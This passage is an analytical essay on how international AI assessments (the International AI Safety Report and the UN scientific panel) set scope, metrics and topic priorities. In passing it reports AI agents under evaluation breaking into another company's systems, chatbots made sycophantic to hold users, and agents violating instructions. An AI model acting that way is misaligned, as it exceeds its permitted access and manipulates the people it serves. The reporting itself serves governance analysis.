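# Choosing scope, metrics and indicators for international scientific assessments of AI

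## What an international scientific assessment of AI is, and who produces one

An international scientific assessment is a review of existing research that a group of experts carries out for governments. The group, called an assessment body, works under a mandate, usually from many states, and reports what researchers know about a subject, what they dispute and what they have not yet found out. Climate science has had such reviews since 1990. Artificial intelligence got its first in 2024 and now has two series, the *International AI Safety Report*, which began as a British initiative, and the reports of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). Unlike climate scientists, AI assessors have no agreed quantity that shows how far their subject has changed, so they have to decide which questions to take up, what to count under each, and which counts to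 publish again the next year. Governments may accept or dismiss a whole assessment based on those decisions.

### How an assessment differs from research, regulation and standards

An assessment body reads many existing studies and judges what they show together, rather than running its own experiments or surveys. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly resolution that created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, asked for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". So the Panel did not time any AI systems itself for its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, but cited a study which found that the length of software task that leading systems can finish has been doubling every four to seven months. An assessment body can identify gaps in the evidence but cannot fill them, and errors in the studies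 it reads carry over into its assessment.

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came close to investigating rather than assessing. Its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), covers a single event, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the Panel also put the incident in the context of wider research on misbehaving agents, and it separated what the incident showed from what might follow.

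An assessment body, unlike a regulator, cannot impose obligations. European Union law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and an assessment body can read those reports but cannot compel anyone to file one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states in its *FAQ* that it "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". It has no power to provide the international framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for in November 2026.

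A standard is an agreed specification of how to do or measure something. People can adopt it voluntarily, and a law can make it compulsory. If there were a standard for counting AI users, an assessment body would apply it. There is little to apply for AI risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda written jointly by AI scientists, reports that current measurement methods generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Guterres also asked for comparable assessments and common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Until those exist, assessment bodies set standards informally by writing many of the definitions themselves.

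### Scope, metric and indicator

The *scope* of an assessment is the set of questions it sets out to answer, together with those it leaves out. For AI adoption, the scope might include how widely people use AI and who does not. A *metric* is a defined way of turning observations into a number, with its unit and method. "Weekly users" becomes a metric once somebody has settled what counts as use and whether a person with accounts at two companies counts once or twice. An *indicator* is a metric that a body reports regularly because it takes the number to show the state of something wider. Weekly users by country, published yearly, is an indicator of adoption, and the body that publishes it needs to justify the claim that the number reflects adoption.

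Both AI bodies have published a figure of this kind. In the second edition of the Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more. Five months later, the UN Panel wrote that over a billion people use conversational AI weekly. The difference between these figures can't be read as growth, because "leading systems" and "conversational AI" cover different things and both figures are lower bounds. A world total also doesn't show how much use varies between countries. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

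The executive summary of the Panel's *Preliminary Report* cites the billion weekly users as evidence of adoption, which fits poorly with the report's own definition. The report describes a chain from technology to access, adoption, diffusion and finally economic outcomes, and it defines adoption as the process of integrating AI into workflows, decisions and production. A student who asks a chatbot for help with homework is a weekly user but has little to do with adoption in that sense, while a bank that runs a model inside its fraud checks has adopted AI and may add no weekly users.

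### The two AI bodies and their models

The Safety Report came first. The British government commissioned it in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, as a review of the science on the risks of advanced AI, with the support of twenty-eight countries and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired it from the start. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 30 people write the report, and over 100 experts contribute in all. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content and the chair has final responsibility. Most of the secretariat works at the UK's AI Security Institute. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide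 variety of tasks, and the 2026 edition is limited to risks that arise at the frontier of what those models can do.

That design drew criticism early. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, praised the interim version but noted that it covered risks and not benefits, that the UK had set the procedures alone, and that most of the few dozen countries involved were rich. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel had recorded a dissent, calling the general tone "excessively negative".

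The UN Panel draws its members from a wider pool. The General Assembly created it without a vote on 26 August 2025, through resolution 79/325. An open call that autumn brought over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The Secretary-General chose 40 people, no more than two of any nationality or affiliation, and the Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour of the appointments and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

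The members, 19 women and 21 men, serve in a personal capacity. In March they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Their mandate is to produce one policy-relevant but non-prescriptive report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military, plus thematic briefs when they see fit. The Preliminary Report came out on 1 July 2026, four months after the first meeting, and covers seven domains, from AI science to human rights and child safety. At the report's launch, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced a first comprehensive report for 2027. The General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel continues in the session that opens in September 2027, so the comprehensive report could well influence that decision.

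Bengio leads both series, and two members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are also senior advisers to the Safety Report. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two series is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent assessments would be.

Discussions of either body usually refer to two older ones. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research, and its counterpart for nature is the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), the IPCC has produced six assessment reports in 37 years, each closely tied to high-level climate policy. Its scientists review the published literature in working groups, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Each cycle takes five to seven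 years. IPBES works in much the same way but has more freedom to form and dissolve working groups as demand changes. At a workshop that contributed to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants noted that the search for consensus has left the IPCC open to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates.

Pouget and colleagues had advised the UN to copy the IPCC, with member states helping to write the text, and to leave fast technical work to a separate annual report. They warned that a purely scientist-led process under the UN might dilute the content on risk without gaining the political benefit of involving governments. The General Assembly chose something close to that scientist-led process. It appoints the panel's members, but no UN organ approves their findings. Whether the warning was right will depend on how governments receive the 2027 report.

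### Where the numbers come from

Neither AI body gathers much data itself, and four outside sources recur in their work. Epoch AI, a research group, compiles data on AI models, computing power and test scores. The Panel took its chart of benchmark results from Epoch AI (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). METR, a non-profit, tests AI agents and estimates the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Stanford University's AI Index is a yearly statistical report on the field. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, keeps a database of AI incidents and supplied scenarios for the 2026 Safety Report.

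Some of the people who supply data for these assessments also help write them. Anson Ho of Epoch AI belonged to the Safety Report's writing group, and Nestor Maslej, who has edited the AI Index, was one of its core writers. They know the figures unusually well, but they are also partly judging their own work. AI companies supply data too, and the UN Panel observes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

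### Why AI has no equivalent of atmospheric carbon dioxide

A climate report can open with one number, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Because the gas mixes through the atmosphere, instruments at a few clean sites can measure a concentration in parts per million that represents nearly the whole planet, and other laboratories can check it. The figure leaves out most of what people care about in the climate, but it gives the rest of the report a reference point.

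In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) gives four reasons why AI offers nothing similar. AI has many attributes, such as capability, reliability and fairness, that overlap and lack firm definitions. The systems change with new data and training. Researchers have to infer most of what they want to measure from indirect signs such as test scores. Performance also varies with the setting, so a result in one domain may not carry over to another.

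The first obstacle is the deepest, because it would remain even with perfect data. Putting systems on a single scale requires a relation like "at least as capable as" that ranks any two of them. Bengio and colleagues describe current capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but still make mistakes counting the objects in a picture. Suppose system A solves 9 of 10 mathematics problems and 4 of 10 counting tasks, while system B solves 6 and 8. With equal weights, B leads 14 to 13. If mathematics counts double, A leads 22 to 20. The ranking depends on a judgment about how much each skill matters, even when the test results are the same.

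Rapid progress makes AI even harder to measure. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the best models went from 36% correct in 2023 to around 95% by the time of the Panel's report, which leaves almost no room to tell a very good model from a better one. Carbon dioxide sensors do not run out of range this quickly. The developers of the most advanced models also control access to them and largely design the safety tests, whereas no one owns the atmosphere.

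The effects of AI also depend on how it is used. The Panel cites American data showing that employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. It contrasts this with Danish data showing effects near zero, and takes the difference as evidence that the same technology produces different results under different institutions. That is plausible, but the American figure covers only young workers, and some of the gap may come from which workers the researchers counted.

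Computing power comes closest to being a rival candidate. It is physical and countable, and Perrier thinks ordinary metrology, the science of measurement, may suit the hardware, while a trait like a tendency to scheme calls for something closer to psychological testing. But computing power is an input, and Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. The amount of computing power used in training is therefore becoming a less reliable guide to what the finished model can do.

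### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Without an anchor of that kind, an assessment of AI depends more heavily on how people judge the body that made the choices. The usual vocabulary for this comes from environmental research. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes three judgements an audience makes. *Credibility* is whether the information seems to meet standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. *Salience* is whether it bears on a decision the audience faces. *Legitimacy* is whether the process seems unbiased and fair, with due regard for the values and concerns of those it affects. All three are perceptions, so governments can judge the same report differently.

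The journal article that followed, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), is usually cited for its claim that science is more likely to influence action when the people who organise it raise its salience, credibility and legitimacy together. A lack of one can undermine the others. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because its authors had pursued questions in which those governments had little interest. In the early IPCC, participants from developing countries began to ask why so few of their own scientists were taking part.

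Cash and colleagues built the framework from a literature review, workshops with practitioners and four sets of cases, on water management on the American Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. None of these cases concerns a technology that a few private firms control. Cash and colleagues argue that each quality has a threshold, but they do not say where it lies, and they acknowledge that they found no formula for balancing the qualities. Saying that an assessment failed because its legitimacy fell below the threshold is therefore partly circular. The tests seem more useful as questions to ask early than for predicting success.

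Salience, credibility and legitimacy apply to single indicators too, as *Assessing the sustainability of freshwater systems* recommends for water indices. For example, a ministry planning digital training might find "weekly users by country" highly salient. Its statisticians might doubt the credibility of a count that only the companies can make, and a government might object to its legitimacy if its citizens mostly use a local service that the count leaves out.

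Improving one quality of an assessment can weaken another, as the appointment of the UN Panel shows. The resolution required geographic balance and due consideration of government nominees. At the February meeting, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, recalled their demand for fair inclusion in AI governance. Such breadth makes the process look fairer, but Ukraine's delegate saw a threat to the Panel's independence. He expressed "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, alleging close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

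Scientists from AI companies raise a similar difficulty. By 2022, over 70% of people with new AI doctorates were going into industry and under 20% stayed in academia, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a post on the OECD's AI site. Industry scientists add to a panel's knowledge of the most advanced systems, but their membership invites doubts about whose interests they serve. Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, is a member of the UN panel. Asked about warnings of human extinction, she said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*). Some readers will put that down to her employer, though Ressa, who does not work for an AI company, also criticised talk of "killer robots" at the same event.

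The resolution requires members to declare financial, professional and personal interests when nominated and throughout their term. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, calls the balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility a "fragile equilibrium" and thinks institutions that fail to manage it lose their authority. Britain's delegate also urged the 40 members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. Published procedures would not remove a member whom some government distrusts, but they would let outsiders see how much any one member could influence the text.

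## Drawing the boundary of the assessment

An assessment body has to decide who sets its scope, which systems count as AI, whether to cover benefits as well as risks, and which domains to exclude. Whoever sets the scope has a large say in the other decisions. The two AI bodies have given that role to different parties, and neither has followed the arrangement used in climate science.

### Who sets the scope

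At the IPCC, experts nominated by governments and observer organisations meet to draft an outline. Member governments then agree the scope, outline, timetable and budget in a plenary session, and the IPCC selects its authors only after that. IPBES follows a similar order. According to Pouget and colleagues, its member states take part in an initial scoping stage that sets an assessment's objectives, scope and outline.

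Agreeing the outline early gives governments a stake in the result. A ministry that asked for a chapter on coastal flooding would find it hard to dismiss that chapter as irrelevant. A scoping stage is meant to prevent what happened to the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which governments largely ignored. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the findings. According to Pouget and colleagues, a 2019 review suggested that IPBES still needed to do more to feed its work into policy.

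Agreeing an outline with governments takes time and gives them some control over the questions. In early 2025, governments agreed the outlines of the IPCC's next three main reports but not their delivery dates. A government that dislikes a question can also try to keep it out of the outline, when fewer people are watching than at the final approval of the text. For AI, the greater danger is probably that the outline becomes outdated. If governments had agreed one in 2021 and followed the IPCC's cycle of five to seven years, it would have had no chapter on chatbots, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

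Setting the scope of the Safety Report takes far fewer steps. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, the governments at Bletchley chose the subject, the risks of frontier AI, and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, decides the rest, while the country nominees only advise him. Bengio and his writers can therefore change the scope between editions without a negotiation.

The UN Panel's arrangement falls somewhere between these. The General Assembly set the outer limits, which changed considerably while diplomats negotiated the resolution. In February 2025 the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) summarised the results of consultations with member states. Its list included assessments of capabilities, opportunities, impacts and risks; early warnings about fast-moving technologies; and research into gaps in countries' capacity.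 It would have let the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly UN meeting that receives the Panel's report, suggest topics. The first full draft, in March, kept capabilities and capacity gaps and added biases in AI models, in a clause that the business organisation ICC (2025) reprinted in its comments. It would also have let a committee of twenty experts define the research areas.

By June, the draft before the UN General Assembly called only for assessments of "opportunities, risks, and impacts", based on existing research. The final text kept this shorter list and contains no clause on who chooses the topics.

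In practice the Panel chose the topics. In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states that it had full discretion over the content. It reports on capabilities at length, even though the word had been dropped from the mandate, and it could hardly have assessed the risks otherwise. Governments can comment afterwards, when the co-chairs appear before the Assembly up to twice a year to hear views, and the Panel has offered to take on new tasks that member states set. But governments have no outline to approve. One with a strong interest in a topic has to press for it informally, which may favour delegations with the staff to do so.

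Researchers at Oxford had proposed writing the topics into the resolution. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended four working groups, on capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, each with 15 to 20 experts. An elected council of 40 states would have approved the final report, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. Naming the groups in advance would have let states with different interests each see a part of the work that concerned them. It would also have guaranteed a place for development, whatever the experts thought most urgent, but made the topics hard to change. The Assembly instead left working groups to the Panel's judgment. The Panel has 40 members for its seven domains, or fewer than six per domain if nobody covers two. The proposal called for at least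 60 experts across four groups.

### Which systems count as AI

The Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI. Pouget and colleagues pointed out that this left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which were already having large effects on societies. They accepted that advanced systems carry distinct risks that deserve separate attention, but said that such systems were only a small part of AI.

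In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrow the scope further, to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They cover misuse for crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons; unreliable systems and loss of control; and effects on labour markets and human autonomy. The 2025 edition also treated bias, privacy, copyright, environmental harm, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research as separate risks. Bengio and colleagues explain that they chose the 2026 scope because the governments at Bletchley had singled out frontier risks, and because they want the report to complement the work of bodies with a wider remit, including the UN Panel.

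The UN Panel defines AI broadly but focuses mostly on the same systems. It describes AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", which includes everything from a crop-disease detector to a chatbot, but calls foundation models and general-purpose AI its "main topic". The wider definition does lead the Panel to report on algorithms that amplify polarising content and on AI in surveillance, much the kind of system that Pouget and colleagues had found missing from the interim Safety Report. The Panel holds that learning from data is what unifies current AI, so a fraud detector that runs on hand-written rules may still fall outside the definition, although it can wrongly cut off someone's benefits just as a learning system can.

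Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) that the definition also leaves out the people and firms who build AI, and traces the change through four official definitions.

| Definition | Objectives | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | systems are "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
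| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | systems are "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| UN Panel, 2026 | not mentioned | "varying degrees of autonomy and adaptiveness" |

The 2019 definition included the people who define a system's objectives and design it. The Panel's version leaves out both the objectives and the design. Salvaggio calls the result a "system from nowhere", a machine that seems to act on its own, and expects this omission to carry over into policy, especially in countries without their own AI researchers.

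The Panel's wording on chatbots supports Salvaggio. It writes that they "have developed sycophancy", meaning exaggerated flattery, to prolong conversations and create emotional attachment. Salvaggio says that training on human feedback strengthened the tendency and that executives then released the models. The Panel describes part of this mechanism, noting that people prefer answers that agree with them and mentioning systems "rewarded for validation", but it doesn't say who rewards them. Salvaggio is also right that data workers hardly appear. The Panel names data annotation as one step in a supply chain that needs more study, but it doesn't describe annotators' working conditions.

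Salvaggio goes too far when he writes that the people responsible for the harms are "effectively absent", because the Panel's full text makes clear who builds these systems. The Panel reports that 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector and that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release therefore "sit inside private firms". It points out that developers set their own risk thresholds and largely design the tests they have to pass. It also calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable" and presents public education about AI as a complement to developers' responsibility, not a substitute for it.

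How much the definition matters therefore depends on whether people read the rest of the report. Salvaggio cites the IPCC as a model because it keeps attributing global warming to human activity. But that attribution comes from the IPCC's findings, while its definition of climate change covers both natural and human causes. The Panel could likewise leave the makers out of its definition of AI and cover their role in its findings. However, legislators copy definitions more readily than findings, as the EU did with much of the OECD's wording, and a ministry that copied only the Panel's definition would miss what the report says about firms. The Panel could easily add to its definition that developers choose the data and the training objectives.

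### Risks alone, or benefits as well

Ireland's complaint that the interim Safety Report was "excessively negative" may have been about scope, since a body that governments ask only about risks will write mostly about risks, however fairly it treats each one. Or it may have been about judgment within that scope, for example if Ireland thought the writers had given too much weight to unlikely harms. The brief dissent, as Pouget and colleagues quote it, doesn't make clear which it was. Adding a chapter on benefits would answer only the complaint about scope. Ireland is a rich country where several large technology companies have their European headquarters, so discontent with the Safety Report's approach isn't limited to countries that fear being left behind.

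The UN resolution included opportunities in the mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel promises a "balanced" analysis, meaning one that weighs data without undue optimism or pessimism. This standard concerns how evidence is handled and doesn't require equal space for benefits and risks. The executive summary nonetheless pairs "enormous" potential benefits with "considerable" risks, which Salvaggio criticises as a "neutrality of extremes".

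He also observes that the Panel tends to draw its examples of harm from large language models and its examples of benefit from other kinds of AI. This is largely correct, and it matters more than the tone. The clearest benefits the Panel cites include AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, earlier detection of breast cancer, and a programme that has screened over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The harms it cites include flattering chatbots, agents that violate their instructions, and fabricated images. Someone who weighs one list against the other is comparing different technologies, and a government could well adopt the screening while restricting the chatbots.

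Covering both opportunities and risks is most useful where one kind of system produces both benefit and harm. The Panel describes a trial in which nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, and those with a tutor that gave guided hints did 127% better. When researchers later tested the students, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the guided tutor reduced this harm. A review confined to risks would report the lost learning, and one confined to opportunities would report the gain in practice. An education ministry needs both results to see that much of the difference depends on the tool's design.

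### The military exclusion

The UN General Assembly excluded one domain, military AI, from the Panel's work, and the wording grew stricter over the summer of 2025. In the early June text, "non-military" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments decided to create the Panel. In the draft sent to the Assembly on 24 June, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. By 17 July the draft limited the Panel's own activities to non-military AI, and the final resolution kept that wording.

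The clause excluding military AI is in the preamble, where the UN General Assembly usually gives background. The numbered paragraph that sets out the Panel's task contains no such exception. The Panel nevertheless quotes the clause as an explicit limit and leaves out military applications and lethal autonomous weapons, though it could perhaps have argued for a broader scope. Following the clause is prudent for a body whose mandate the Assembly may soon reconsider. The exclusion probably also helped the resolution pass without a vote, since states with military AI programmes had less to fear from it.

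The boundary of the assessment divides chemical and biological misuse awkwardly. The Panel excludes such misuse from its mandate to the extent that it concerns the military domain, but includes misuse by non-state actors, which it lists as a gap in the evidence. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use biological agents, but researchers still poorly understand how large the risk is and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic.

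This line depends on who uses the technology, which makes it hard to apply to research on the technology itself. If researchers found a model that helps people with basic training grow a dangerous virus, the result would be relevant to both a terrorist cell and a small state's weapons programme, but the Panel would be allowed to discuss only the terrorists. A group that a government secretly funds would not fit neatly into either category. Much of what historians know about the difficulty of making biological weapons comes from state programmes, especially the Soviet Union's, so a strict reading of the limit could also deprive the Panel of evidence about non-state actors.

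Cyberattacks raise the same problem, but the Panel draws no such line for them. It describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found old flaws in widely used operating systems, a capability any military would value. Its sources on malicious use include Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign that relied on AI agents, which Anthropic attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. Espionage need not be military, so the Panel may well be within its mandate, but the *Preliminary Report* contains no test for telling which cyberattacks are military.

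### Breadth and the two-report plan

Pouget and colleagues described the choice of scope as a dilemma. A report limited to the risks of advanced AI implies that those risks are the priority, which frustrates countries more worried about missing out on the technology or having no ownership of it. Pouget and colleagues had in mind low-income countries as well as China and France, and thought the findings might not lead to global action without their support. A broader report could win these countries over, but it takes longer and gives governments more to disagree about. Countries such as Britain and the United States might also worry that it diluted the discussion of risk.

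Events at the UN support the point about countries that want access. When the Assembly created the Panel, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, named capacity-building as a core priority that the group had not given up, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Russia, China, America's allies in Europe and Asia, and many developing countries voted for the Panel's members in February 2026. China then asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to the United Nations record of the meeting. The *Preliminary Report* has a section on countries' capacity to influence how AI develops. Breadth does not fully explain the support, because a UN body would attract votes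 that a British initiative would not. Also, 72 of the Assembly's 193 members recorded no vote, which may mean absence or a wish to avoid taking sides.

The United States objected on different grounds from those Pouget and colleagues had expected. Its counsellor, Lauren Lovelace, told the Assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and that Washington would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also called the selection of members "non-transparent", to which Guterres replied in effect that three UN bodies had independently reviewed the candidates. None of these objections concerned the list of topics. At the August 2025 meeting where the Assembly settled the Panel's scope, the American delegate had called for a vote on a different resolution but let the one on AI pass. A government that wants the UN to stay out of AI would probably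 have rejected a narrow panel too. American opposition leaves a large gap in the Panel's support, because the country holds 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters.

Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports to resolve the dilemma. The UN would publish a broad one every few years, written jointly by scientists and governments. A group of independent scientists would publish a narrow one on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, and governments would do little more than endorse its questions. The narrow report would need a permanent host outside the UN. Pouget and colleagues considered the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, a worldwide association of scientific bodies, but found each imperfect. The two groups could share advisers, experts or staff, while staying separate enough that a political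 dispute in one would not delay the other.

The two reports now divide the scope roughly as planned, but the institutions behind them look different from the plan. The Safety Report still depends on Britain's AI Security Institute. Scientists write the UN's annual report without governments. This arrangement resembles the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, whose scientists are appointed by the General Assembly and whose reports governments review but do not approve. Pouget and colleagues had thought that model would suit AI less well. They argued that it works for radiation partly because the science is fairly stable and the committee stays away from the technology's economic benefits. The UN Panel has a similar structure, but the science it covers is moving fast and its mandate includes economic benefits.

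The delays they feared from a broad report have not appeared so far, since the Panel published four months after its first meeting. But the Panel gave up depth and consistency. Its findings on all seven domains fill 18 pages. In the executive summary, the Panel writes that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the chapter on the economy it writes that roughly 60% of employment in the United States is in jobs that did not exist in 1940. Neither report covers some subjects fully. Bengio and colleagues no longer treat copyright as a separate risk, partly because others have the wider remit, and the Panel mentions it only in passing.

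Bengio chairs both the Panel and the Safety Report, which goes further than the overlap of staff that Pouget and colleagues suggested. The Panel cites the 2026 Safety Report at least seven times, and having an existing synthesis on advanced AI must have helped it to cover so much so quickly. Pouget and colleagues had warned, however, that some states might reject a UN report that relied on the independent report as its only source on those risks. The Panel has nearly 400 references, so it is some way from relying on a single source, but Salvaggio has already traced its definition of AI to Bengio's concern with existential risk. The text gives this claim little support, because much of the definition follows the OECD's wording, but having the same chair makes such a charge easy to make and hard to refute.

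The division of subjects may not last either. The Panel devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control, which is one of the Safety Report's central topics. If later briefs also cover that report's central topics, governments will receive two reports on advanced AI, both chaired by the same person.

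## Choosing priorities and timing within the scope

Two assessments with the same scope can still draw governments' attention to different problems. Suppose both cover AI-generated abuse images and loss of control over AI agents, but one opens with a chapter on the images and the other gives them a paragraph near the end. A minister who reads only the first few pages of each will come away with different ideas of what is urgent. Assessors rank their topics whenever they decide what goes first or what gets a separate brief, even if they never discuss a ranking. Unless they state a method, readers can't tell whether the order was carefully considered or reflects the interests of whoever did most of the writing.

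### Criteria for ranking topics

Assessors usually have five criteria to choose from. Severity is how much harm or good a development could do, including how many people it would affect and whether anyone could reverse the effects. Likelihood is the chance that it happens within a stated period. Multiplying the two gives an expected harm, but the likelihood of a catastrophe that has never happened is mostly a matter of judgement, and careful experts may differ widely.

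Strength of evidence is how much sound research there is on the topic and how well the results agree. People often confuse it with likelihood. If nobody has studied a harm, its likelihood is unknown, which is different from low.

Whether a problem needs international action depends on whether countries could deal with it separately. A government can set rules for AI toys on its own, but tracking AI failures alone is harder. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's September 2026 thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, reports that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

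The last criterion is whether another body already assesses a topic well, in which case the topic ranks lower. The risk is that two bodies each leave a topic to the other, as the Safety Report and the UN Panel have roughly done with copyright.

Child health researchers have a documented procedure for combining criteria like these. The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, an international group, developed it in the 2000s to help funders decide which studies to pay for first. It runs in five steps:

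1. A small group of managers sets the context, such as the population, the period and the purpose of the exercise, and chooses a few criteria. The standard ones are whether a study could answer the question, whether the resulting treatment would work, whether health services could deliver it, how much disease it could prevent and whether it would narrow inequalities.
2. Technical experts propose research questions, and the managers merge them into one list.
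3. Each expert scores every question against every criterion, working alone. A yes counts 1, a no counts 0 and "undecided" counts 0.5. Experts leave a blank where they don't know enough to judge.
4. The managers average the answers, which gives each question a score between 0 and 100.
5. A wider group of people with a stake in the result, such as health workers and members of the public, weights the criteria. The managers then recalculate the ranking and publish it with a measure of how far the experts agreed.

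The procedure ranks research questions for funders, so an AI body would need different criteria. Averaging also can't correct for a blind spot the experts share. Two of the procedure's features would still work well there. The blanks keep an expert's lack of knowledge from counting as a low score, and the experts who judge the facts don't make the final decision on how much each criterion matters.

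That division of labour helps with an objection that Bradley McNeil, who studies the politics of AI governance, has raised against the UN Panel's "strictly scientific, non-political mandate". *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that deciding which risks deserve attention is a political judgement, however evenly the evidence is weighed. He is right about the weights, because technical analysis can help estimate how severe a cyberattack would be but can't settle whether severity should count for more than fairness between countries. If a body publishes its weights, a government that dislikes the ranking can dispute them without dismissing the science. It is harder to decide who should set the weights. Member states are the obvious candidates at the UN, but this would give them some of the control over topics that the Panel's design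 has so far denied them.

### What happens when evidence counts

The choice of criteria can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees on the scores. Suppose a body has scored two topics from 1 to 5, AI help with biological weapons (topic A) and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse (topic B).

| | Severity | Strength of evidence | Need for joint action | Total | Total without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
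| Topic A | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Topic B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 8 |

With all three criteria weighted equally, B leads 13 to 12. Without strength of evidence, A leads 10 to 8. The body can also give evidence a weight *w* relative to the other two criteria. A then scores 10 + 2*w* and B scores 8 + 5*w*, so they tie when *w* is two-thirds. If evidence counts half as much as each of the other criteria, A leads 11 to 10.5. If it counts three-quarters as much, B leads 11.75 to 11.5. Few experts could say with confidence which of these weights is right, but the choice determines whether the report puts A or B first.

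Weighting by evidence favours harms that are already visible, because most evidence accumulates after a harm has begun. It also favours harms in places where researchers work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that studies of AI's impacts are concentrated in high-income, English-speaking settings, and gives an example of what they may miss. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A body that scored topics by the number of good studies would probably rank this harm low, even though it exists now. So a heavy weight on evidence would not reliably help those who want more attention to the present harms of AI, particularly in poorer countries.

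If the body ignored evidence when ranking topics, any sufficiently frightening scenario would score 5 for severity and rise to the top. One compromise is to require a plausible mechanism and at least some supporting observations for each topic, rank the topics that pass by severity and need for joint action, and print the strength of the evidence next to each one. The body would then word a finding more cautiously when the evidence is weak, but would not rank it lower.

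### The dispute over the UN Panel's priorities

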